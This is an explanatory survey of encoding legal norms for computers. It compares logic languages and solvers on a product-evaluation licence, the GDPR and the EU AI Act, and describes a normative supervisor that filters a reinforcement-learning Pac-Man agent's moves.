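| Publishes without approval, removes in time | Prohibited | Prohibited | Obligatory | Permitted | Compensated violation |
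| Publishes without approval, then tweets | Prohibited | Prohibited | Obligatory | Prohibited | Uncompensated violation |
| Publishes and tweets with approval | Permitted | Permitted | Not obligatory | Permitted | Full compliance |

### Gaps in the contract and in the rules

None of the three situations involves a commissioned evaluator who lacks approval. Article 4 obliges her to publish and Article 2 forbids it, and the contract does not state which prevails. The superiority relation above does not rank the two rules, so the program would derive neither duty. Batsakis et al. and Robaldo et al. both rank the duty to publish higher, though Robaldo et al. acknowledge that this ranking is their own addition. Under the opposite ranking, a licensor could suppress an unfavourable independent review by withholding approval.

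Even with this addition, the rules that Robaldo and colleagues print oddly require a commissioned evaluator without approval to publish her results but forbid her to comment on them. This is because the rules make a commissioned publication obligatory without also marking it as permitted, and the exception for comments requires a permission. Batsakis and colleagues include an extra rule that permits her to publish.

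The original rules also set no priority between Art2.2 and Art5.2. If a licensee with approval to publish breaches some other article, Art2.2 permits publication and Art5.2 forbids it, so the program does not derive the prohibition that Article 5 was meant to restore. Batsakis and colleagues add the missing priority.

None of the nine rules derives `violation` either. Another program has to compare the obligations with what the licensee did and add `violation` as a fact if there is an uncompensated violation.

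The rules contain no times either. A licensee who removed the results after a month would fulfil the same duty as one who removed them within an hour, and approval obtained after publication would still count as approval. Robaldo and colleagues left time out because it requires distinguishing achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. An agent must fulfil an achievement obligation, such as removing the results within 24 hours, at some point before a deadline. It must fulfil a maintenance obligation, such as not publishing the results, throughout a period.

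Still, these gaps are easier to find in a list of rules than in ordinary code. Governatori, Idelberger and colleagues also sketch the contract in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts in which the programmer has to spell out each step and work out by hand how every event changes every obligation and permission. The order of the steps affects the result. Their sketch lifts the ban on publishing for commissioned evaluators, which their superiority relation does not do. It also ends the licence whenever the licensee publishes while publication is forbidden, without checking whether she removed the results. Unless other code resets the record of publication, she would lose her licence in the first situation.

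### Uncertain conclusions and computing time

When two rules conflict and neither ranks above the other, the designer must also decide what happens to conclusions that depend on them. Batsakis and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant is responsible. A responsible defendant is guilty. The law otherwise presumes a defendant not guilty, and a defendant who is not guilty receives compensation.

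They ran the case on SPINdle, a program for defeasible logic that also handles obligations and permissions. By default, SPINdle uses ambiguity blocking, which treats responsibility as unproved, so it concludes that the defendant is not guilty and is entitled to compensation. With the alternative setting, ambiguity propagation, the doubt about responsibility extends to guilt and compensation, and SPINdle concludes nothing about either.

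A court might want to acquit on such evidence but require firmer proof of innocence before awarding compensation. *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2023) extends both methods to DDL and discusses patterns in criminal law that need the two together. The designer can specify which method a condition requires in the paper's annotated version of the logic.

Deriving all the conclusions of a DDL theory takes time linear in the size of the theory. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues show that this remains true when the logic includes strong and weak permissions. Unlike some ASP solvers, a DDL reasoner does not have to search through alternative sets of conclusions. Batsakis and colleagues list a much higher worst-case complexity for the extended form of ASP they tested. In practice the difference was small, and every program they tried took at most about 0.3 seconds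 on a 96-rule encoding of American drug-reporting regulations.

The linear bound applies to rules about particular statements, such as "this licensee published these results". A rule about all licensees contains variables, and SPINdle needs a separate copy of it for each combination of individuals. With 100 licensees and 100 products, a rule with one variable for the licensee and one for the product could need 10,000 copies.

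### Exchanging rules between programs

An organisation may want to use its encoded licence in more than one program. LegalRuleML is an XML format for legal rules, which the standards body OASIS adopted in August 2021. With it, an author can mark obligations and permissions, state that one rule overrides another, and list in order the duties that follow a violation, much like a chain with ⊗.

LegalRuleML has no formal semantics, so a file does not determine which conclusions follow from its rules. Robaldo and colleagues call it "semi-formal" for this reason and report that no available program reasons with it directly. Someone first has to translate the file into a language such as SPINdle's. Two translators could treat an unranked conflict differently, for example if one blocks the ambiguity and the other propagates it, and so get different answers from the same file.

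Robaldo and colleagues report that compensatory norms are common in legal texts but that researchers have seldom encoded them. They know of no collection of existing legislation that uses LegalRuleML's list for duties that apply after a violation. The largest LegalRuleML collection, which has about 1,000 rules from the EU's data protection regulation, contains no compensatory norms.

ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language) is a more specialised format, for policies about the use of data and other digital content. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made it a recommendation in 2018. A policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, and a prohibition can have a remedy, which is a duty that arises if someone violates it. Article 2 might look like this in part:

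```
"prohibition": [{
  "target": "http://example.com/results",
  "action": "distribute",
  "remedy": [{ "action": "delete" }]
}]
```

In ODRL, a duty can have a consequence, which is a further duty that arises if the agent does not fulfil the original one. The agent then has to fulfil both, whereas the next duty in a ⊗ chain replaces the original. ODRL does not allow a remedy or a consequence to have its own consequence, so the invoice with two successive rates of interest would need some other encoding.

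A policy can state whether permissions or prohibitions prevail when they conflict, but this setting applies to the whole policy. The licence needs permissions to prevail in one case and prohibitions in another, since approval overrides the ban on publishing while Article 5 overrides the permission to use the product. An author would therefore have to write such exceptions into the conditions of individual rules. The 2018 recommendation explains remedies and consequences in prose, and members of the W3C's ODRL community group have since drafted a formal semantics for evaluating policies.

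### The same licence in six languages

Robaldo and colleagues encoded their simplified licence in six languages. SPINdle and ASP are two of these, and the other four are:

- SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a web standard for checking RDF graphs against constraints, with a proposed extension for rules that add new facts;
- DLV, an ASP system in which the programmer can rank groups of rules;
- PROLEG, a system built on the programming language Prolog to model how lawyers and judges reason;
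- Arg2P, which builds a graph of the arguments for and against each conclusion.

In SPINdle, the ban on publishing and its exception for approval take three lines, shown here with shorter names:

```
Art2a[O]: evaluated => -publish
Art2b[P]: approved => publish
Art2b > Art2a
```

The label `[O]` with a minus sign makes publication prohibited. These rules concern one licensee only, whereas the ASP rules use variables to cover all licensees. With the names changed again, the main ones are:

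```
prohibited(P) :- unauthorised(P,X,R).
obligatory(removal(P,X,R)) :- unauthorised(P,X,R), done(P).
compensates(removal(P,X,R),P) :- unauthorised(P,X,R), done(P).
compensated(P) :- compensates(A,P), done(A).
violation(P) :- prohibited(P), done(P), not compensated(P).
```

Here `unauthorised` is true when P is an act in which licensee X publishes results R and neither approval nor a commission applies, and `done` means that an act actually takes place. If P takes place, the program names the required removal `removal(P,X,R)`, makes that removal obligatory and records that it would compensate for P. Another rule checks whether the same licensee actually removed the same results. If so, the program reports no violation, but the answer set still contains the facts that publication was prohibited and took place.

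The public version of SPINdle has no ⊗ operator, so compensation needs extra rules there too. Two other systems, RuleRS and Regorous, add the operator to SPINdle, but their source code is not public.

To measure speed, Robaldo and colleagues generated random cases, each with its own licensee, product and actions, and ran them on an ordinary PC. They tested ASP with two solvers, clingo and DLV2.

| Program | How Article 1 states its exception | Time for 10 cases (s) | Time for 50 cases (s) |
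|---|---|---|---|
| ASP (clingo) | `not exceptionArt1b(Ev)` | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| ASP (DLV2) | `not exceptionArt1b(Ev)` | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| DLV | `art1b:art1a { ... }` | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| SHACL | `NOT EXISTS` and an execution order | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle | `Art1b > Art1a` | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG | `exception(prohibited(Ev), permitted(Ev))` | 0.398 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P | `sup(art1b, art1a)` | 398.338 | 1927.389 |

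Arg2P took 32 minutes for a task that clingo and DLV2 finished in less than a tenth of a second. Robaldo and colleagues had expected the graph of arguments to slow it down, but not by this much, and they left Arg2P out of the larger tests.

DLV2 was the fastest with up to 200 cases. Clingo performed best when the number of cases stayed at 10 and the number of rules grew through up to 200 renamed copies of the licence. PROLEG and SPINdle each took more than 15 seconds on the largest of these rule sets, despite SPINdle's linear complexity.

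The comparison shows little about legislation in which hundreds of different rules interact because, as Robaldo and colleagues acknowledge, the copied rules add no variety. The timings also exclude the time needed to copy SPINdle's rules for each individual and to convert RDF data into ASP. SHACL can use RDF data directly, so its disadvantage would be smaller in an organisation that already stores its records as RDF.

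### Speed and readability

The fastest programs in the comparison are harder to write for than those with a superiority relation. In ASP and SHACL, the programmer must invent a marker for each exception, such as `exceptionArt1b`, add it to the general rule and write another rule to derive it. Calegari and colleagues make the same point in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* about a doctor's liability for harm, where the rule needs an added condition for doctors who used their knowledge correctly. With a superiority relation, the programmer leaves the general rule unchanged and adds a single line.

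PROLEG's developers originally used markers like those ASP needs, but replaced them with the `exception` statement after feedback from lawyers and law students. This supports the claim that explicit priorities are easier to read, at least for the people who would have to check a legal encoding, though Robaldo and colleagues did not test readability themselves.

Arg2P's special symbol for obligation applies to a single action, and a rule cannot refer to "any obligatory action", so the licence needs four separate rules to detect violations where ASP needs two. Letting the symbol cover several statements at once would create another problem if it followed SDL, because the program could infer from "it is obligatory that x publishes r, x is a licensee and r is a result" that x is obliged to be a licensee. Robaldo and colleagues report that LegalRuleML's symbols for obligation have the same difficulty.

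PROLEG and Arg2P were also the only programs in the comparison that explained their conclusions. A licensee who loses her licence would want such an explanation, so that she knows the tweet was the reason. PROLEG presents its reasoning as a dispute in which a plaintiff tries to establish a claim and a defendant raises exceptions. An ASP solver returns an answer set without showing which rules produced it, and working out why a conclusion is missing from the set is especially hard.

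One way to combine these advantages is to write rules in a readable language and translate them for a fast solver. Earlier work showed that PROLEG and ASP are mathematically equivalent, so translation is possible, but Robaldo and colleagues warn that it might make the results harder to explain.

Governatori (2024) takes this approach with DDL in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*. He wrote the logic's proof method as an ASP meta-program, meaning a program that takes the rules of another language as its data, and tested its performance on benchmarks. The documentation of the code, *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)*, lists support for strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters and both ways of treating ambiguity. An author can therefore keep `Art2b > Art2a` in the source and let clingo do the computation. Because such a program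 treats the rules as data, it could also record which ones it applied and which it discarded, as a starting point for an explanation.

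## The GDPR and the AI Act as machine-readable rules

Statutes contain many duties that arise from a breach, where the product-evaluation licence has only one, because lawmakers expect some people to break the rules and decide in advance what should follow. For example, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data lawfully. Under Article 17, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. This duty to erase is a contrary-to-duty obligation. It is not compensatory, because a controller that erases the data may still owe a fine or damages.

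Article 5 of the GDPR contains a similar pair of duties in a single clause. Personal data must be accurate, and if they are not, the controller must take reasonable steps to erase or correct them without delay.

### Contrary-to-duty norms in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 16 obliges providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to ensure their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system already on the market does not conform, Article 20 obliges it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

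Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, puts this into the form of Chisholm's four sentences:

1. High-risk systems ought to comply with the requirements.
2. It ought to be that if a system does not comply, the provider takes corrective action.
3. If a system complies, the provider must not take corrective action.
4. The system does not comply.

The Act does not contain the third sentence, and according to a footnote, "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". The "need not" reading avoids Chisholm's contradiction because it creates no duty to leave the system alone that could conflict with the duty to correct it.

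The duty in Article 20 also depends on what the provider believes. A provider with good reason to suspect a fault must act even if the system turns out to be fine and no rule has been violated. If the system is faulty but the provider has no reason to suspect it, the provider has violated Article 16 but does not yet have to take corrective action.

Under Article 36(4) of the AI Act, one party's failure creates a duty for another. Notified bodies assess whether certain high-risk systems conform to the Act, and a national notifying authority designates and monitors these bodies. If a body no longer meets the requirements in Article 31, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. An encoding therefore has to state who bears each duty. The compensation operator ⊗ would be a poor way to join the two duties, because the body would count as having made up for its failure as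 soon as the authority punished it.

The same paragraph obliges the authority to investigate when it has sufficient reason to think that a body "no longer meets" the requirements. Article 30 allows the authority to designate only bodies that have satisfied them. Read strictly, this is a condition on the moment of designation. A body that falls short later has not violated it, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional obligation. To encode this reading, the logic must express "before". Lawniczak's alternative ignores the timing and treats the requirements as a standing duty, so the investigation follows a violation. An auditor would record a violation by the body only on the second reading.

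Providers do not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre published input/output logic in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "given a, x is obligatory". The pair has no truth value and works like an entry in a table, where a program looks up the facts and reads off the obligations. A norm without conditions is written (⊤, x), where ⊤ is always true.

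Five rules allow a reasoner to derive new pairs from the original ones. Robaldo, in *Towards compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL* (2021), lists them as follows:

| Rule | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input (SI) | (a, x) | (b, x), if b implies a |
| Weakening the output (WO) | (a, x) | (a, y), if x implies y |
| AND | (a, x) and (a, y) | (a, x ∧ y) |
| OR | (a, x) and (b, x) | (a ∨ b, x) |
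| Cumulative transitivity (CT) | (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) | (a, y) |

Different selections of rules give different output operations. The simplest uses SI, WO and AND, and amounts to this procedure:

1. Collect everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Find the norms whose conditions are in that collection.
3. Return everything that follows logically from the obligations in those norms.

Adding OR allows reasoning by cases. Suppose one norm requires a controller to keep a record if a child consented, and another requires it if a parent did. A controller that knows only that the child or the parent consented can then conclude that it must keep a record. CT provides a form of deontic detachment, because an obligation already derived can help to trigger another norm. The four standard operations are the simplest one and its extensions with OR, with CT, and with both, the last of which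 uses all five rules.

None of the rules of input/output logic turns a fact into an obligation, so "the data were processed unlawfully" can be an input without unlawful processing becoming obligatory. With the dyadic operator, by contrast, it was obligatory for Jones to stay at home given that he stayed at home. However, the input/output rule WO brings back Ross's paradox, and WO and AND together allow a deontic explosion.

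### Unlawful processing and the duty to erase

Suppose that a contract also obliges the controller to keep any customer data that it processes lawfully. There are then three norms:

- N1: (⊤, lawful)
- N2: (¬lawful, erase)
- N3: (lawful, ¬erase)

If the controller has processed the data unlawfully, an operation that includes CT produces an explosion:

1. (¬lawful, lawful), from N1 by SI.
2. (¬lawful ∧ lawful, ¬erase), from N3 by SI.
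3. (¬lawful, ¬erase), from lines 1 and 2 by CT.
4. (¬lawful, erase ∧ ¬erase), from N2 and line 3 by AND.
5. (¬lawful, anything at all), from line 4 by WO.

Makinson and van der Torre solve this by constraining the output, deriving obligations only from the maximal sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. The same method applied to the burning building example, but here a norm conflicts with something that has already happened.

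Any set that contains N1 outputs "lawful", which contradicts the fact that the processing was unlawful, so N1 is excluded. N2 outputs "erase" and N3 outputs nothing because its condition is false, so the two are consistent. The only maximal set is {N2, N3}, and the controller's only duty is to erase the data. If the processing had been lawful, all three norms would have stayed, and the controller would have had to keep the data.

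### The missing violation

The objection to this method is the drowning problem. The output includes the duty to erase but omits the duty the controller violated, even though any fine depends on that violation.

One can reply that the output only has to specify what the controller ought to do now. N1 is still in the rulebook and still applies to other data. A separate check can find violations by testing each norm in turn. A norm (a, x) is violated if the facts imply both a and ¬x, as they do for N1 here. Robaldo similarly separates working out what is obligatory from checking what agents did in the 2021 paper. He adds that research on input/output logic had concentrated on the first task and hardly studied the second.

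This reply works for processing that has ended. A controller that is still processing the data unlawfully can stop, so the duty to process lawfully should still guide it. The designer can handle this by attaching dates to the facts. The constraint should then remove only the duty about past processing, which can no longer be changed, and keep the duty to process lawfully from now on.

### The example in a theorem prover

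LogiKEy, which Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and van der Torre presented in 2020, is a framework for testing different logics on legal and ethical rules. It uses higher-order logic, in which statements can refer to properties and functions as well as individuals, so other logics can be defined inside it. Each statement of the embedded logic becomes a function that returns true or false for each possible world, and "obligatory" becomes an operation on such functions. Existing tools for higher-order logic can then reason in the embedded logic. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, for instance, Sledgehammer searches for proofs and Nitpick for models and counterexamples.

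Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain practices, in SDL. For Articles 16 and 20 she needed a logic for contrary-to-duty obligations and chose Carmo and Jones's system, which separates ideal from actual obligations. The GDPR example has the same structure, so it requires only a change of names:

```
A0: personal d
A1: for all x: personal x → O(lawful x)
A2: for all x: ¬lawful x ∧ personal x → O(erase x)
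A3: for all x: O(lawful x ∧ personal x → ¬erase x)
Situation: ¬lawful d
```

Lines A0 to A3 hold in every possible world, but the last line holds only in the actual one. If d were unlawful in every world, nobody could fulfil the duty in A1, and the axioms would be inconsistent.

In the AI Act version, Nitpick found a model, so the axioms are consistent, and Isabelle proved the duty that the violation triggers. Nitpick also found a counterexample to the claim that someone ought to kill everyone, so the axioms do not imply every obligation. With the names changed, the same results show that the controller ought to erase d and that absurd duties do not follow. Unlike constrained output, this encoding keeps the violated duty, because O(lawful d) follows from A0 and A1 whatever the controller has done.

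The formal version differs from the Act and from the four sentences above. It makes informing the authorities the duty that follows a violation, whereas Article 20 begins with corrective action. Its condition is that the system fails to comply, not that the provider believes it does. It also moves the "ought" in the second sentence. If "ought" governed the whole conditional, as in the English wording, nobody could infer the duty from the violation.

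Duties like those in Article 36(4) proved harder. Lawniczak first embedded a logic of agency that also covers time, in which an operator means "this agent sees to it that". Nitpick could not find any model for it, presumably because all its models are infinite. She then tried two extensions of Carmo and Jones's system:

- **A separate obligation operator for each type of agent.** Contrary-to-duty obligations caused no problems, and Nitpick found models with up to two possible worlds. But a duty could only apply to providers in general, not to a subgroup of them.
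- **One operator that takes the agent as an input.** This allowed duties for subgroups, but it struggled with contrary-to-duty obligations, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world.

The experiments did not cover beliefs, exceptions or the temporal notions in the Act.

### 966 formulae and no program to run them

Lawniczak's tests involve a few paragraphs at a time. The DAPRECO knowledge base covers far more of the GDPR, in 966 formulae. Its developers wrote the formulae by hand in about four months with a purpose-built editor, as part of a two-year project, and published them in LegalRuleML.

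The formulae use reified input/output logic. "Reified" means that acts are objects, as in the ontology for the burning building. A formula can therefore state that a certain company processed Jack's data at a certain time and that this processing must be lawful. Each formula is still a pair of condition and conclusion, and belongs to one of three sets:

- O, for obligations. Prohibitions also belong here, as obligations to do the contrary.
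- P, for permissions.
- C, for constitutive rules, which define what counts as what. For example, processing counts as lawful if the data subject (the person whom the data are about) has consented.

Nobody has built an automated reasoner for this logic. In *Deontic Logic Reified* (2026), Robaldo, who co-authored the knowledge base, acknowledges that it therefore remains a theoretical result. It shows what a language needs to express to represent the GDPR, but a company cannot use it to check its own records.

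The knowledge base has no compensatory norms. It encodes the duty to delete or correct inaccurate data as an ordinary rule with the condition "the data are inaccurate", and the rule has no link to the duty that the controller has already violated.

### Obligations as SHACL shapes

In his 2021 paper, Robaldo translated some of these formulae into SHACL, the web standard for checking RDF graphs. An obligation becomes a shape, which is a constraint that the data should satisfy:

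```
:CheckLawfulness a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :PersonalDataProcessing ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :is-lawful ; sh:hasValue true ] .
```

This requires every act of processing to be lawful. Constitutive rules become SHACL rules, which add facts before the check. To decide whether a child's consent makes the processing lawful, three rules run in a fixed order:

1. Look up the minimum age of consent in the child's country.
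2. If the child is younger than that, mark the processing as an exception.
3. If no exception applies, mark the processing as lawful.

A SHACL validator reports violations by listing every act of processing that fails the check. But Robaldo explicitly leaves contrary-to-duty reasoning aside, and the translation does not derive a duty to erase. Constrained output has the opposite gap, because it derives that duty but no longer shows the violation.

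In his 2026 manuscript, he criticises this approach on two grounds. The third rule depends on the absence of an exception, a form of default negation that lawyers find hard to work with. The programmer also has to number the rules by hand. If the third rule ran before the second, the program would mark the processing as lawful based on an eight-year-old's consent. Numbering becomes laborious when hundreds of rules interact. A forthcoming version of SHACL should reduce this problem by deriving the order from the dependencies between rules.

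### Chapter II of the GDPR in SPARQL

Robaldo's replacement, Deontic Logic Reified, extends the ontology for irresolvable conflicts with exceptions and time. He used it to translate Chapter II of the GDPR, which sets out the regulation's principles, along with exceptions to those norms from other chapters. The work took about a month and produced 65 rules: 26 that create obligations, permissions and the like, 24 constitutive rules and 15 exceptions. Each rule is a SPARQL query. Shortened and with its variables renamed, the one about inaccurate data looks like this:

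```
CONSTRUCT { ?duty a :DeleteOrRectify, :A-Obligatory ;
            :has-time ?period ; :has-object ?data ; :has-agent ?who }
WHERE { ?data a :inaccurate .
        ?act a :ProcessPersonalData, :Rexist ; :has-time ?before ;
            :has-object ?data ; :has-agent ?who .
        ?period :is-without-delay ?before }
```

`Rexist` means that the processing actually takes place. The prefix `A-` marks an achievement obligation. The regulation does not define "without delay", so Robaldo uses 24 hours as a placeholder that a judge or another authority would have to replace. In his example, John processes Jack's inaccurate data from five to six in the evening and deletes them at one the next morning. The program infers that John has complied.

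An action fulfils an achievement obligation if its time overlaps at all with the obligation's period. A deletion that begins an hour before the deadline and ends a week later would therefore still count as compliance. A maintenance obligation, such as keeping the processing lawful, requires the action to cover the whole period.

The duty to erase unlawfully processed data is in Chapter III, which Robaldo has not translated. A rule for this duty would need an explicit fact that the processing was unlawful. The translated rules can only derive that processing is lawful, and under the open world assumption, failing to derive this does not show that the processing was unlawful.

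The journal *Semantic Web*, which publishes its reviews, asked Robaldo for a major revision of the manuscript. One reviewer recommended acceptance, one minor revision and one rejection. Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel, who recommended minor revision, considered the claim of "large-scale legislative coverage" too strong for a translation of one chapter. Robaldo answers in the manuscript that Chapter II contains at least one example of every type of norm in the knowledge base, but the classification into types comes from his own earlier work.

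### Testing the rules

To test the rules, Robaldo wrote sample facts that would trigger each one and recorded the expected result. The rules form trees, with a norm at the root. Below the duty to process lawfully, for instance, are two of the grounds that make processing lawful:

- **Consent.** This does not count if the data subject is under 16, unless her country has set a lower age that she has reached.
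- **The public interest.** This does not count if the data subject objects, unless the processing relates to a legal claim.

A program follows each branch from the root and adds one set of facts at a time. It runs seven tests for this tree of seven rules. Each test checks whether the expected conclusions appear and whether the exceptions block the right rules. The method caught misspelled variables, missing conditions and incorrect filters.

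The tests never combine facts from different branches. Robaldo justifies this by pointing out that the two grounds are independent, so testing them together would only give the two results side by side. Rodríguez-Doncel objected that cross-references between articles may break this independence in other legislation. The tests also check the rules only against their author's expectations, and no second person checked the translation. Robaldo does not claim that the tests show that the encoding is legally accurate.

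He then compared the program's speed with that of his earlier SHACL reasoner on randomly generated sets of facts, in which each rule's conditions had a 50% chance of being included:

| Program | Average over 5 sets (s) | Over 10 sets (s) | Over 15 sets (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic Logic Reified | 1.95 | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| SHACL reasoner | 3.12 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

The new program took about 40% less time. Robaldo attributes this to superiority relations, but he also replaced a general-purpose SHACL library with leaner code for handling the graph, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The columns differ only in the number of sets averaged, so they do not show how either program scales with more data. He did not include an ASP solver, although ASP was the fastest approach in the comparison of six languages on the licence.

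### Whether superiority relations keep the rules monotonic

A reasoner is monotonic if adding facts never removes a conclusion. Robaldo argues that superiority relations keep rules monotonic, which would make the order of execution irrelevant. In his system, a rule with exceptions first derives its obligation or prohibition anyway and notes which exceptions need checking. If an exception applies, another rule records that it "defeats" the original conclusion. Two general rules then label each item:

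- An item is active if everything that defeats it is inactive, or if nothing defeats it.
- An item is inactive if something active defeats it.

Only active items count when the program checks compliance.

The GDPR's rules on biometric data, such as fingerprints, provide a test. Article 9 prohibits processing them to identify someone, with an exception for explicit consent. Suppose that the program learns three facts about Jack, one after another:

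| New fact | What it defeats | Processing to identify Jack |
|---|---|---|
| He has consented | The prohibition | Not prohibited |
| He is 14 | The exception for consent | Prohibited |
| The age of consent in his country is 14 | The exception for children under 16 | Not prohibited |

Each new fact reverses the previous verdict, so the reasoner as a whole is not monotonic. Any system that handles exceptions must have this property, because an exception withdraws a conclusion that would otherwise hold. The default negation now appears in the first labelling rule. In SPARQL, this rule contains two nested `NOT EXISTS` clauses, which check for a defeating item that the program has not yet labelled inactive.

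A weaker version of the claim is correct. New facts can add obligations and "defeats" links but cannot remove those already recorded. The legal author does not have to write negation into the norms, because the labelling rules contain it once for the whole system. That is an improvement over the SHACL version for a lawyer who maintains the rules.

The order of execution still matters, because the program should label the items only after it has found every exception. These SPARQL rules add facts and never delete them, so if the program labelled the prohibition on processing Jack's data "active" before it discovered his consent, the prohibition would keep that label and later also receive the label "inactive". The reviewer who recommended rejection asked Robaldo to explain why this cannot happen. The manuscript describes labelling as a second phase that begins when the first has finished,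 which would prevent the conflicting labels. Two phases are much easier to manage than a number for each rule. The exceptions also must not form a loop.

Some rules do not fit into two phases. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing is lawful if the controller needs it to fulfil a legal obligation. Robaldo's rule checks that the controller has an obligation but not that the obligation is active. If an exception excuses a company from filing a report, processing personal data for the report still counts as lawful under the rule. Adding "active" to the condition would correct this, but the program would then have to label some obligations before it had finished deriving the consequences of others.

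## Pac-Man under rules checked before every move

Robaldo's GDPR rules check a record of what a company has already done. An agent that acts on its own also needs a check before it acts, while it can still do something else. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds such a check to a program that had already learned to score points in the arcade game Pac-Man. The check removes any move that would break a norm, such as a ban on eating ghosts.

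### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as an arrangement of Pac-Man, ghosts and pellets in the maze. It takes an action, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. Over many steps it learns a policy, which selects an action in each state to maximize long-term reward. Neufeld and colleagues use Q-learning, in which the agent learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate.

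In this version of the game, Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of 97 food pellets and loses 1 point per time step. It gains 500 points for eating all the food pellets and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. Two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. After Pac-Man eats either of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

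A designer could discourage eating ghosts by deducting points for it during training. The agent then learns a single value for each move that combines pellets, time, danger and penalties, so nobody can tell from that value which norm made the move unattractive, or whether any norm did. The deduction also does not guarantee compliance, because the agent may score more by violating the norm even after losing the points. If the designer changes the norm, the agent has to retrain from scratch.

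### One move

The normative supervisor keeps the norms outside the learned policy. Before each move, it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the list of available moves. It translates the positions and the norms into a theory in defeasible deontic logic, the same language used to encode the product-evaluation licence, and passes the theory to the theorem prover SPINdle.

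Suppose that Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is in the same column at row 5. With shortened names, the theory includes these facts and rules:

```
pacman_2_3    ghost_2_5    scared

range: pacman_2_3, ghost_2_5 → inNorthRange
vegan: ⇒O ¬eat
north: scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North
```

The supervisor and the policy then choose a move as follows:

1. From the two positions, SPINdle derives that the ghost is within range of a move north. That move would put Pac-Man next to the ghost, which could then step into the same cell.
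2. The vegan rule has no conditions and no rule opposes it, so eating the ghost is prohibited.
3. The last rule turns this into a prohibition on moving north.
4. The supervisor deletes "north" from the list of moves.
5. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

The supervisor cannot predict where the ghost will go, so it counts a move as a violation if the move could reasonably lead to one. The policy does not change, so the designer can revise the norms without retraining it. She gets a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one, by deleting the rule that protects the orange ghost.

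### When every move breaks a norm

In a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, Pac-Man might eat a ghost whether it moves or stands still. The supervisor looks for the least bad move. For each available move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs the prover SPINdle again and reads its log. The move's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the policy chooses among the moves with the highest score.

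In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trace this criterion to Kumārila, a seventh-century Mīmāṃsā author who held that, when commands conflict, one should prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The score counts every rule equally, so it does not reflect how serious a violation is.

The same procedure can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues modelled one on the gentle murderer, requiring that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it does so while standing still. They tested it on a position from one of their violation reports, with one scared ghost directly east and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping all violate the ban on eating ghosts. Either move also violates the new norm, so the supervisor recommends stopping.

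Whenever no move complies, the supervisor saves a report with the positions and the available moves. An auditor can see from this report that Pac-Man had no compliant option, which a low Q-value would not show.

### A thousand games

The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games. The 2022 paper covers eight sets of norms, most of them over 1,000 games. It also compares two learned policies. The "safe" policy never learned to tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and avoids them all, while the "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. These are results for the hungry policy:

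| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| All-or-nothing: vegan, but after eating one ghost Pac-Man may eat any | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Switch: vegan, but after eating one ghost Pac-Man may eat that colour again | 90.6% | 1,215.8 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

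Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from about 1,740, and won almost as often as before. Its average score fell by about 400 points, roughly 350 of which had come from eating ghosts. The check was also fast, taking SPINdle 1.1 milliseconds on average. Finding the least bad move took about 46 milliseconds in the rare cases when it was necessary.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a vegan Pac-Man has no compliant move in only two kinds of position. One is a corridor with a ghost on each side of him, which accounts for the vast majority of violations. The other is a dead end with a ghost at the entrance, which occurred once in two thousand games.

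Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor detecting a violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it immediately. The supervisor's reasoning was correct, but the supervisor checked the move before the ghost became scared, when the rule did not yet apply.

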